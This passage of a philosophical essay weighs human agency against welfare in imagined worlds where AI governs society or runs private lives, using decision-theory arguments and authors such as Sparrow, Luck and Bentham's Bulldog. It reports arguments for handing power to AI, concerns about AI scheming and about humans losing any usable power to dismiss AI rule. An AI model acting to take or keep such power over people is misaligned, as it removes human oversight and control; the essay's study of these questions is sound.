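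This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires alone might defuse a bomb, but cutting both would set it off. It is then right to cut the red wire only if you leave the blue one alone. The treaty and the law don't interfere like this, because each has the same risk and benefit whatever happens to the other.

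Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already used this argument against absolute prohibitions. In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, and shooting him is the only way to save them, but nobody is sure whether he is threatening them on purpose. Huemer also credits a 1983 version by von Magnus. He extends the argument to any ranking in which one reason always outweighs another, including rankings of outcomes.

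A defender could apply the limit to a whole series of acts, so that a country that had signed the treaty could no longer pass the law. Huemer replies that even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was 0.01 percent, a thousandth of the limit, they would have to stop after 1,054 convictions, because the chance that they had punished at least one innocent person would then exceed 10 percent. If each jury counted only its own verdicts, a jury that had already convicted someone would need stronger evidence than a new jury would.

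Counting past risks is just as awkward when the risk is to self-government. If the treaty has expired and the country still governs itself, the treaty no longer poses a danger, so it seems pointless to forbid the law because of it. But if the government ignores past risks, it can apply the 10 percent limit afresh to every measure. Before the first of twenty such measures, there is about a 71 percent chance that self-government will not survive them all.

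Another defence limits the risk to each individual instead of the risk that someone will suffer. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. No individual civilian in the cities faces more than a 10 percent risk, so a 10 percent limit for each person would require him to destroy a city. This defence also wouldn't help with the treaty and the law, because citizens lose self-government together and each faces the full 11.6 percent risk.

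### Comparing expected agency first

Decision theorists usually compare uncertain options by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The obvious way to fit lexical priority into this method is to give the worst outcomes an infinite negative value, but then every option with any chance of such an outcome is equally bad. Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor with three drugs for a fatal disease. One has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, another a 1 percent chance and the third a chance of one in 100 million. The doctor should clearly choose the third, but if the patient's death has infinite negative value, she could pick any of them.

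Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical priority can still offer satisfactory guidance if we use more of decision theory's tools. We can give every option two finite numbers, such as its expected agency and its expected welfare, and look at welfare only when options tie on agency. In the human-run world, the treaty has a 6 percent chance of reducing agency from 0.80 to 0.50, so its expected agency is 0.782. The treaty and the law together have an expected agency of about 0.765. A country can rank these options, and the doctor can see that the third drug is best.

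However, the country must then reject both measures, because doing nothing has an expected agency of 0.80. Even a one-in-a-billion risk to agency would also rule out a measure, however much it improved people's lives. Some option is always permissible, but welfare still almost never affects which option the country should choose.

Lee-Stronach lets people ignore possibilities that are unlikely enough. The right cut-off depends on the context, and is the one that would have the best expected results if people followed it as a rule, given their limited time and evidence. It is based on how likely possibilities are relative to each other. For example, people might ignore a possibility if another is more than 99 times as likely. This ensures that they never ignore every possibility, because the most likely one always remains.

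In Lee-Stronach's example, an official who puts public safety above passengers' enjoyment has to decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. If she keeps the current limit, there is a 45 percent chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a harm to safety of 2. If she raises it, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but the harm is 1,000. The expected harms are 0.9 and 1, so keeping the limit is safer. But if she ignores the 0.1 percent chance, raising the limit seems to do no harm to safety.

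Lee-Stronach presents this result as sensible, but the possibility the decision-maker ignores contains all of the expected harm from raising the limit, and that harm is greater than the expected harm from keeping it. If safety comes first, it is hard to see why she should choose the option with the worse expected effect on safety. Lee-Stronach also admits that this reason for ignoring small risks depends on our limitations. Someone who could handle very small probabilities accurately would have no reason to ignore them, and tiny risks would again determine every choice.

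The cut-off also brings back the problem with the treaty and the law. Suppose the country ignores possibilities that are less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. There is a 5.6 percent chance that only the treaty would end self-government and an 88.4 percent chance that neither measure would. The ratio is about 1 to 16, so the country ignores the risk from the treaty, and the same goes for the law. But if we combine all the ways of losing self-government into one possibility, the ratio is about 1 to 8, and the country has to consider it.

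Lee-Stronach replies that a moral theory must specify how to describe the possibilities before anyone applies the cut-off. For a danger that threatens everyone equally, such as a nuclear disaster, it may be right to combine the possibilities. That seems right for self-government too, since it hardly matters which measure ended it. But each measure alone would still pass at about 1 to 16, while the two together would fail, so the country could still adopt either one but not both.

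### Ignoring what would need an explanation

Smith also compares expected values one at a time and lets people ignore some risks, but thinks low probability is the wrong test. Suppose 10 pills in a pile of 10 million are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. Your friend has a headache, and you ignore any outcome less likely than one in 5 million. If you treat each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, so you ignore them all and hand over a pill. If you treat them as a single outcome, its chance is one in a million, which is too likely to ignore, so you don't hand one over. If you treat every pill in the pile as a separate outcome, you have to ignore everything that could happen, so the method gives no answer. Lee-Stronach's odds avoid that last result, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict.

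Smith proposes ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that we would need a special explanation if they came about. You can ignore the risk of a fatal crash when you drive to a pharmacy in a well-maintained car, because a crash would need an explanation such as failed brakes or a sudden illness. But if you take a pill at random, you can't ignore the risk that it is poisonous, even if only one pill in a billion is, because picking that pill would need no special explanation. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't let you ignore the risk, because picking one particular pill is no more abnormal than picking any other.

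This fits some common judgements that ordinary expected value theory cannot explain. Many people say they would never accept a gamble between winning $10 and dying, whatever the odds, but would cross a quiet street to pick up a $10 bill. Expected value theorists often conclude that these people are in fact willing to risk death for $10. On Smith's view the choices differ because a death while crossing the street would need special explanation, whereas a death in the gamble would not.

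The method also avoids permitting two measures separately while forbidding them together. On Smith's definition, a loss through either the treaty or the law is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of those two losses. So if people may ignore the risk from each measure separately, they may also ignore the risk from adopting both.

But if each failure would be abnormal enough to ignore, people could ignore the combined risk from all twenty measures, even though the chance of permanently losing self-government would be about 71 percent. Smith acknowledges that the method can class a very likely outcome as ignorable and calls this "troubling". Smith suggests requiring more abnormality when the stakes are high, and notes that people may ignore such risks but don't have to.

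The method has other drawbacks. Like any lexical ranking, it violates the standard axiom of continuity, on which an intermediate outcome is always exactly as good as some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. Its advice can also change when we divide the outcomes more finely, although Smith proves that the advice eventually stops changing.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that Martin Smith's method lets people ignore extremely severe risks. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* accepts this and argues that ignoring such risks is sometimes correct. Suppose a driver is choosing between grocery shops, and the road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so that she is very slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, stop vital negotiations and cause a nuclear war. If she counts this risk, it could outweigh the shops' prices and the length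 of the drive. It is sensible to leave it out. But it is less clear that a government should ignore an unlikely but permanent loss of self-rule, especially if it makes thousands of such decisions.

### A one-in-a-million chance of paradise

Someone who gives agency a finite weight can deal with small risks more simply. Huemer suggests that if a loss that is certain gives us a reason of weight W against an act, a loss with probability p gives us a reason of weight p × W. If λ is 200, losing 0.30 of agency is as bad as losing 60 units of welfare, so a 6 percent risk of that loss is as bad as losing 3.6 units. The treaty and the law are each worth adopting if they each bring more than 3.6 units. Together they would then bring more than 7.2 units, and their combined risk of 11.6 percent is as bad as losing only about 7.0, so the country may adopt both.

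The same multiplication causes trouble if welfare has no ceiling. Consider a gamble that is certain to reduce everyone's agency from 0.80 to 0.10. With a weight of 200, this loss of 0.70 costs 140 units. In return, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone gains 200 million units of welfare, and otherwise they gain nothing. The expected gain is

200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200

which is more than 140. The gamble therefore counts as an improvement, although it is almost certain to take away most of people's control over their lives and give them nothing for it. Raising λ to 2,000 only means that the prize has to exceed 1.4 billion units.

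*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes the general view behind such gambles: for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls this view recklessness and shows how hard it is to avoid. In its story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and she accepts. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her ticket gives her less than a one in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night.

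Every trade seemed better than keeping the ticket she had, but the last ticket is plainly worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. It can be "reckless" and rank the last ticket above the first. It can be "timid", so that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. Or it can give up transitivity, which would also disrupt many ordinary choices.

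Recklessness causes further problems when prizes have no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of welfare if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. With any finite λ, people should give up all their agency to play. But if λ is 200 and they start with agency of 0.80, they lose the equivalent of 160 units, and the chance of winning more than that is only 1 in 128. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness also conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it implies any chance of an infinite prize is better than any finite prize received for certain.

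### The price of refusing

The simplest way to refuse these gambles is to cap how much welfare can count. If people start with welfare of 10, no gain in welfare under the capped formula makes up for losing 0.70 of agency, so they should refuse the gamble whatever the odds. They should accept a loss of 0.30 only if the chance of a prize is above 60 percent, because the loss subtracts 30 points and extra welfare can add less than 50. Lee-Stronach suggests a cap as another way to model moral priorities, because it also handles small risks sensibly. A one-in-a-billion risk to agency would no longer rule out a medicine that greatly improved everyone's life.

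However, a cap makes people timid. Suppose everyone has welfare of 990, which is worth 99 of the possible 100 points. They can take a gamble with a 99 percent chance of any amount of welfare they like and a 1 percent chance of falling to zero, with no change in agency. The gamble is worth less than 99 points, so they should refuse it, even if the prize is a billion times their current welfare.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes this look worse. A machine has a 10 percent chance of working and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A second machine is just as likely to work and would usually save 10,000 lives, but in 1 percent of the cases where it works, it would save only 999. The second machine is surely better. We can keep changing it in the same way, each time saving ten times as many lives in the good case and one fewer in the bad case. After a thousand changes, the machine has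 a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this machine is better than the original. But a timid theory can imply that no number of lives is worth reducing the probability of saving people from 10 to 9.9 percent. Someone who accepts that theory would have to deny that every change was an improvement, although each change is 99 times as likely to save vastly more people as it is to save one fewer.

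A cap on total value also makes our reasons for helping people depend on distant events. If the universe already contains a huge amount of happiness, helping people here might add almost nothing to total value. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people could become trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

Lee-Stronach finds a similar difficulty with a cap on the value of curing headaches. Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to cure headaches because the only alternative is a charity with a small chance of saving a life. She then receives another $1,000. If the headaches she has already cured count toward the cap, curing more is worth very little and she should switch charities. If they don't, she should give to the same charity again, but then giving in many small instalments would be better than giving all at once,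 because the cap would apply to each instalment separately.

We could avoid these problems by capping welfare within each life and then adding up the results. But the total can still favor reckless gambles when enough people are involved. Suppose a gamble takes 0.70 of agency from each of 8 billion people and has a one-in-a-million chance of creating ten quadrillion people with welfare of 90 and no agency at all. The certain loss is 560 billion points, and the expected gain is 900 billion.

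Capping happiness but not suffering has a different weakness. If each unit of welfare below zero counts for 10 points, removing a one-in-a-million chance that everyone falls more than 7 million units below zero would be worth giving up 0.70 of everyone's agency. A ruler who wanted absolute power would only need to persuade people that this chance existed.

More caution about risk does not help much unless the caution is extreme. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives less weight to the probability of better outcomes. If that person squares the probability, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but a prize of more than 140 trillion units still makes up for losing 0.70 of agency.

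Ignoring very small probabilities would stop these gambles, but the verdict would then depend on how finely we divide the outcomes, as it did with the pills. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, in which people ignore only the very best and very worst possibilities, except to break ties. But a government that ignored the worst thousandth of possibilities could still take a 1 in 2,000 risk of permanent dictatorship for a trivial benefit. Smith's test wouldn't solve the problem either. If a lottery decides who wins the enormous prize, a win needs no special explanation, so under that test people cannot ignore the chance of winning.

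### Which problem is worse?

Lexical priority gives bad advice in many more situations than a finite weight does, because almost every decision carries a tiny risk to agency, and that risk outweighs any gain in welfare unless the view includes some way to ignore it. A finite weight gives strange advice only when the possible gain is enormous. With a weight of 200, the prize in the one-in-a-million gamble had to be about two million times the welfare of anyone in the four worlds.

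There may also be a natural limit to how well a human life can go. If nobody could gain more than 10,000 units, a chance of gain below 1.4 percent could never justify losing 0.70 of agency, and we would not need to cap how much welfare counts. But nobody knows where such a limit lies, and even a small chance that there isn't one could bring the problem back. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about moral uncertainty: people who use expected utility to choose between moral theories become reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory.

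Lexical priority does not protect people from recklessness either. When two options tie on agency, people still have to compare the welfare each would produce, and the devil could make them the same offers. If the view puts total agency first, the same problem arises with agency. Suppose 8 billion people could each give up 0.70 of agency for a one-in-a-million chance of creating ten quadrillion people with agency of 0.80. The certain loss is 5.6 billion units of agency and the expected gain is 8 billion, so lexical priority would require the gamble.

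Anyone who values a good that has no natural limit faces Beckstead and Thomas's three options, whether or not they care about agency, so the paradox is not a special reason to reject a finite weight. Huemer's problem affects only people who think one good outweighs any amount of another. Unless these people ignore some risks, they also value the slightest chance of keeping more agency above any certain gain in welfare. Beckstead and Thomas find a very similar result troubling for infinite prizes, but here it arises for ordinary amounts of agency.

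## How does each view rank an AI-run world with much higher welfare?

If the scores of the four worlds are certain again and their populations are equal, each formula puts them in a definite order.

| View | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority for total agency | Human-run | Small-loss | AI-governed | AI-managed |
| Finite weight above 9,000 | Human-run | Small-loss | AI-governed | AI-managed |
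| Finite weight from 300 to 9,000 | Small-loss | Human-run | AI-governed | AI-managed |
| Finite weight from 129 to 300 | Small-loss | AI-governed | Human-run | AI-managed |
| Finite weight below 129 | Small-loss | AI-governed | AI-managed | Human-run |
| Capped welfare | Small-loss | AI-governed | Human-run | AI-managed |
| Logarithmic agency (k = 50) | Small-loss | AI-governed | Human-run | AI-managed |

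Both views rank the small-loss world above the AI-governed world and the AI-governed world above the AI-managed one, because the three have the same welfare and differ only in agency. The views disagree only about where the human-run world belongs. Lexical priority puts it first. A finite weight puts it above another world only if the weight exceeds that world's break-even rate, which is the welfare gained divided by the agency lost. The rate is 9,000 for the small-loss world, 300 for the AI-governed world and about 129 for the AI-managed world. At a weight of 200, the small-loss world scores 258, the AI-governed world 200, the human-run world 170 and the AI-managed world 120. Someone with that weight thinks people would be better off overall if AI replaced their parliaments, but not if it ran their private lives as well.

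The capped and logarithmic formulas rank the worlds in the same order as a weight of 200, but the three rankings can differ if AI keeps raising welfare. At a weight of 200, the AI-managed world ranks above the human-run one once its welfare passes 150. Under the logarithmic formula this happens at about 114, and under the capped formula it never happens.

Rawls's rule requires a society to secure a list of liberties, rather than to maximise its people's total agency. The AI-governed world fails because its people no longer have political liberties that decide anything, and no gain in welfare can justify that. The AI-managed world also fails, and it violates more of the list, since an AI that directs individual lives would override people's freedom of conscience and association. The small-loss world passes if its missing 0.01 of agency lies outside the core of every listed liberty. Both it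 and the human-run world would then satisfy the liberty principle, so their ranking would depend on Rawls's second principle, which probably favours the richer one. Rawls's rule could therefore rank the small-loss world first, which lexical priority for total agency never does.

If the human-run world, with welfare of only 10, is too poor for Rawls's rule to apply, his view could justify a temporary AI government but not a permanent one. In a poor society, he allows restrictions on liberty only as a way of reaching conditions in which everyone can have the full set of liberties.

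### Which agency do people lose?

The agency scores combine collective self-rule and control over private life. The AI-governed world scores 0.30 lower than the human-run world because its people lose collective self-rule, so we can divide the human-run world's 0.80 into 0.30 for self-rule and 0.50 for control over private life. The AI-governed world keeps the whole 0.50. If someone gives lexical priority only to control over private life, the two worlds tie on that measure, and the AI-governed world ranks higher because it has more welfare.

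Bales similarly separates the losses into incapacitation in daily life, disenfranchisement of humanity as a whole, and domination, which for Bales requires illegitimate power. People in the AI-managed world suffer all three. People in the AI-governed world are disenfranchised and arguably dominated, but not incapacitated.

Bales also points out that one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain more years in which to act. An AI that ended poverty and illness could likewise give people more control over their own lives, though it might not leave them free to use it. Bales thinks this danger is greatest if AI systems pursue goals with no limit in time or scale, because they might treat even slight human interference as a threat and suppress it.

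Suppose AI government raised personal agency from 0.50 to 0.70. A lexical view of personal agency would then rank the AI-governed world higher, even with no gain in welfare. A lexical view of total agency would still rank the human-run world higher, by 0.80 to 0.70, if self-rule contributes 0.30 to the total. If self-rule contributes only 0.10, the human-run world scores 0.60 and ranks lower. Defenders of lexical priority don't need an exchange rate between agency and welfare, but those who rank worlds by total agency still need one between personal and collective agency.

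The size of the loss also depends on who held power before. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. Under a human dictator, most people already have no share in self-rule, so AI government would take little collective agency from them. A commenter on an article at Forethought, a research organisation, argues that most people in democracies also have hardly any political power, and that they might lead freer lives under "a benevolent Emperor Claudius" than they do today. Each citizen may indeed have little influence on decisions, but this argument leaves out the standing of a citizen who has no master, which was the best reason for counting self-government separately for each person.

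Bales mostly sets aside whether these forms of disempowerment are bad, and so does not rank the worlds. Bales does say in a footnote that the harm of domination must be weighed against other benefits, which implies that this harm, at least, has a finite weight.

### Would a friendly superintelligence still be a master?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers took control, people might be lucky enough to become their pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even then people would be unfree. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. Power over people counts as domination if its holder can use it arbitrarily, without having to answer to their interests and opinions, and a pet's owner has this kind of power over the pet even while letting it roam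 the whole house.

Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. If it interfered only for their good, it would still be a benevolent dictator. It could instead ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as a civil service does. But citizens can check a government that stops listening, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. Even an AI that was certain never to want to harm people would be able to harm them if it did want to. Only an AI that could not act against human interests would leave people free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one.

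Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have a strong reason to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

If Sparrow is right, the AI-governed world should get a lower agency score. If the score falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the break-even rate against the human-run world drops from 300 to 90 / 0.60 = 150. Someone who gives agency a weight of 200 would then switch from preferring the AI-governed world to preferring the human-run one, by 170 to 140. Sparrow's argument can therefore change the ranking without changing how much agency matters.

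Sparrow's argument doesn't show that a dominated world is worse no matter how high its welfare is. That conclusion would require lexical priority, or at least a cap on how much welfare can count, and Sparrow asserts neither. Sparrow says that the benefits "would need to be spectacular indeed" and allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances. These remarks fit either a heavy finite weight or a threshold view, but Sparrow doesn't choose between them.

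The argument also applies to the human-run world. If a superintelligence exists but leaves people to govern themselves, it still has the power to interfere, so on Pettit's theory it still dominates them. The human-run world keeps its score of 0.80 only if no superintelligence exists or people can control it. Keeping AI out of government would not be enough to prevent domination, which is why Sparrow wants people to reconsider AI research itself.

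Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning would count against God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. God's goodness would not prevent this domination, because Sparrow denies that benevolence can. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God does not exist. People who would welcome God's existence, whether or not they believe in it, must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

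This won't persuade people who would rather have no God for Sparrow's reasons. The comparison also favours AI more than it may seem, because Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, whose perfect goodness follows from God's other attributes. But people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and they could be wrong.

Luck suggests rejecting the premise that we should want to be free, at least without qualification, and defends this with two imaginary futures. In both, technology makes people decadent, and they decide to attack alien civilisations that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops them. Luck prefers the second future, even though its people are less free, and concludes that we should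 want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while a well-motivated AI can still interfere when it is right to do so.

Luck says that the benefits of interference must be weighed against the loss of freedom. It would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. Luck doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given loss of freedom.

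But these examples do not show that higher welfare can make up for people's own loss of agency. The AI in the second future restricts one group to save the lives and freedom of others. Even someone who gave lexical priority to total agency could approve, because the aliens would otherwise lose far more agency than the AI takes from humanity. The example of the abusive parent is similar, because the parent harms someone else.

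Luck's comparison with child-rearing is closer, because the same person loses freedom and gains welfare. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it entirely would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. But Luck accepts that dominating children may be permissible when dominating adults is not, because children cannot yet run their own lives. The AI-governed world is better than the human-run one only if adults who can govern themselves gain enough by losing the power to do so. Luck does not argue that they would, and doubts that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold power over them.

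Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, object to the idea of a benevolent AI that decides how much freedom people need. They consider such an AI highly problematic if people grasp how it works, and even more so if they don't.

There is good reason to think that understanding matters. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) compares two people who make the same choices and do equally well. One succeeds by chance, while the other understands why the choices were right and is therefore more self-determining. Similarly, a society that relies on systems it cannot understand is less self-determining than it could be, although nobody needs to understand everything. Joseph Raz offers a partial way around this problem. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains, he thinks an authority can be legitimate if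 following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and they can judge this from its record without understanding its reasoning. But they must still be able to tell whether the record is good, which is hard if the AI knows far more than they do.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki's objection does not require lexical priority. If AI rule is worse when people don't understand it, then it can be more or less bad, and someone who gives agency a finite weight can score an opaque government lower on agency than a transparent one. Under lexical priority for total agency, the AI-governed world ranks below the human-run one whether its government is opaque or transparent.

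### Outsourcing one's own life

The AI-managed world raises a question that the philosopher Mikhail Valdman asked about outsourcing self-government, namely why you shouldn't let someone else run your life if they could do it better than you can. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* suggests that a person who very much wants a satisfying career and a suitable partner might be glad to let experts choose both, because her life would then finally go the way she wants. She would have reason to refuse only if she did not really care about finding a good career and partner.

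Her willingness to delegate two decisions does not show that she would accept a world in which an AI directs her whole life and she cannot leave. She might want to find a partner herself, as a climber wants to reach the summit on foot rather than by helicopter. She might also let experts choose her job while keeping the right to resign. Her case supports the AI-managed world only if we also assume either that control over one's life has no intrinsic value or that the gain in welfare outweighs it, as it would if that control had a finite weight below 129.

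Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* objects that a good life is an activity, not a set of results. People develop by struggling with hard decisions and learning from mistakes, so even perfect results would leave them undeveloped if someone else had done the choosing. This is a good reason to think choosing matters. But if development is part of what makes a life go well, counting it under both welfare and agency would count it twice. The argument supports a weight above zero, but it gives no reason to think that development is worth more than 90 units of other welfare, and it falls far short of supporting a weight of 129.

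Krook makes the much stronger claim that nothing can adequately compensate for lost autonomy. Krook describes life under a superior AI as a catch-22 in which people can either assert their agency and get worse results, or submit and become something like slaves. Of all these writers, Krook comes closest to stating lexical priority. But the claim concerns a loss of autonomy so great that people no longer determine their own beliefs, values and relationships. One can agree that no reward makes up for such a loss and still accept a large reward for a tiny loss, as the capped formula allows. Krook's claim therefore requires only weak superiority.

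### The case for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that AI should eventually make most of the decisions on which humanity's future depends. He argues that AI could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could act fast enough to deal with dangers that develop too quickly for human institutions.

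Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only if there were strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming. The AIs would also need stable preferences, skill at moral philosophy and a willingness to revise their values, and they would have to prove themselves first in less important roles, such as running a company. Amoral AIs that maximised profit would not qualify. These conditions are meant to ensure that the welfare gain is real, but other writers doubt that it would be. Jan Kulveit and co-authors, for example, argue that once people lose their influence, their welfare may not stay high.

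Bentham's Bulldog argues mainly from the number of beings affected, expecting nearly all future sentient beings to be digital and fearing that people would neglect their interests, as they have neglected those of animals. If AI would treat these beings better, at least billions of them would benefit for every person who loses political influence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that democratic participation may have only instrumental value, but adds that even if it matters more than that, the stakes "simply outweigh" the loss. Bentham's Bulldog therefore explicitly gives participation a finite weight and adds up gains across individuals.

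With so many beneficiaries, the exact weight hardly matters. If λ is 300, losing 0.30 of agency is as bad as losing 90 units of welfare. Among a billion beneficiaries, a gain of less than a ten-millionth of a unit each would make up for that. If λ were a thousand times larger, the gain needed would still be less than a ten-thousandth of a unit each. Someone could resist this by refusing to add up tiny benefits, as Voorhoeve's rule allows. But Bentham's Bulldog is mainly worried about horrific suffering, and a being that faces it has a strong enough claim to count under that rule.

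In the article's comparison, people lose power and most of the benefits go to others, whereas in the four worlds the people who lose agency are the ones who gain welfare. A person could accept the handover for the sake of digital minds and still think that no gain to humanity alone would justify it. Someone else could accept AI government for people's own benefit but refuse to make them give up self-rule for anyone else.

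The article also gives an argument based on agency alone. If digital minds have a claim to govern themselves, a society in which only humans have power disenfranchises most of its members. Giving digital minds political rights would reduce total disenfranchisement, but there would be so many of them that they would make nearly all decisions. A view that gives total agency lexical priority, and counts the agency of digital minds, could therefore favour the handover however much humans lost.

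Even Rawls's rule, which rejects AI government without elections, might allow a democracy in which most voters are AIs. Each human citizen would keep a vote that counted as much as anyone else's, although humanity as a whole would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. This depends on whether AIs have interests and aims of their own, which would make them citizens rather than tools.

A reader at Forethought raises the serious practical objection that companies and states can rewrite AI minds in ways they cannot rewrite human ones, so they could produce vast numbers of digital voters who all supported their makers. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs under such control would not be virtuous, and that the article supports handing over power only to virtuous ones. But if a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for the handover and then rewrite them, nobody would know whether that condition held,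 and human power would then pass to the company.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which people control the solar system and AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. People would lose influence mainly over places that few of them care about. If this reduced human agency by only 0.01, the outcome would resemble the small-loss world more than the AI-governed one, and anyone who gives agency a weight below 9,000 would accept it for a welfare gain of 90. But Sparrow could object that people would control the solar system only as long as the AI respected the agreement, so the loss of agency would be small only if people could enforce it.

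The welfare gain is also uncertain. A follow-up article, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. It adds that AIs would probably come closer to those answers than people even if they did not find them. To see how uncertainty affects the ranking, suppose AI government has a probability p of raising welfare from 10 to 100, and otherwise changes nothing except agency. The break-even rate becomes

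λ* = 90p / 0.30 = 300p

If p were 60 percent, the rate would be 180, so someone with a weight of 200 would prefer the human-run world. The 60 percent in the follow-up is about moral knowledge, not welfare, so we cannot simply use it as p. But doubts of about this size could change the preference of someone whose weight lies between 180 and 300. If a failed handover also made people worse off, smaller doubts would be enough.

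### Does consent change the ranking?

Bales uses an example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show that power over people need not disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent, and the coach uses this power to improve their skills and careers. If citizens' consent makes an AI government's power legitimate in the same way, the government does not dominate them in Bales's sense, and anyone who lowered the agency score because of domination should raise it again.

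Pettit's theory is stricter. A decision avoids being arbitrary only if people can contest it effectively, so their initial agreement is not enough. The coach's players can presumably leave the team, while citizens of a world government have nowhere else to go.

Consenting to permanent AI rule by vote does not restore collective agency either. The AI-governed world still lacks the 0.30 for self-rule, so its rank stays the same under both lexical priority and a finite weight.

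Consent matters much more when we ask whether anyone may create that world. If agency is a side constraint, taking self-rule from people against their will is wrong, but it may be permissible if they all consent. Billions of people are very unlikely to all agree, and future generations cannot consent. A majority vote would therefore leave many people under a system they never accepted.

A threshold view can allow this if the gain is large enough. With the threshold function given earlier, where K is 20 and m is 150, imposing AI government requires a gain of more than 20 + 150 × 0.30 = 65. The actual gain is 90, so a majority may choose AI government for everyone without everyone's consent. Imposing AI management of private life requires a gain of more than 125, so each person may refuse it.

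Consent also counts for less when people cannot understand what they are agreeing to. Voters might know that an AI had raised incomes in a trial region without knowing how it would use permanent power. Their consent would be better informed if they could renew or withdraw it after seeing the results.

### The power to take it back

A power to dismiss the AI would change the ranking, because that power is itself a form of agency. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, where people hand power to politicians. If people could remove an AI government as easily as they now vote out a human one, they might keep all 0.80 of their agency. The two worlds would then tie on agency, and even lexical priority would rank the AI-run world higher for its greater welfare.

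But under lexical priority, welfare decides the ranking only if the two worlds are exactly tied on agency. If delegation reduced agency by just 0.05, perhaps because people took less part in public debate, the human-run world would still rank first. Under a finite weight, the break-even rate would be 90 / 0.05 = 1,800, so most people who care a great deal about agency could still prefer the AI-run world.

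It is harder to ensure that people could use this power. *Cognitive Comparability* points out that a legislature can supervise a central bank because it can judge the bank's performance and take its authority back. With a far more capable AI, the relationship may be reversed, since the AI would understand people much better than they understood it. *Cognitive Comparability* therefore requires that some human institution be able to override or dissolve the arrangement using only the abilities it has. A proposal must meet this and five other requirements, including accountability and non-domination, and failing any one makes it inadequate. Good results therefore cannot compensate for the lack of a usable power to override or dissolve the arrangement. The requirements work like side constraints on the design of institutions and do not rank one world above another.

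People's power to dismiss the AI could also fade even if the AI never resisted. Krook expects people to lose critical thinking and decision-making skills as they rely more on AI. After two generations, citizens might still have the legal right to dismiss it but no longer know how to run a health service or a power grid. Any reasonable voter would then leave the AI in charge. To keep the power usable, people would have to keep practising the work of government, which would probably reduce the welfare gain.

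To include this doubt in the ranking, let q be the probability that the power to dismiss the AI is illusory, so that agency is 0.50 instead of 0.80. If welfare is 100 in either case, the expected loss of agency is 0.30q and the break-even rate is 300 / q. This rate is 3,000 if the chance of illusion is 10 percent and 600 if it is 50 percent. Someone with a weight of 1,000 should therefore accept a handover that is 90 percent likely to be reversible but reject one that is 50 percent likely to be. Someone who ranks expected agency lexically should reject the handover if there is any chance of illusion.

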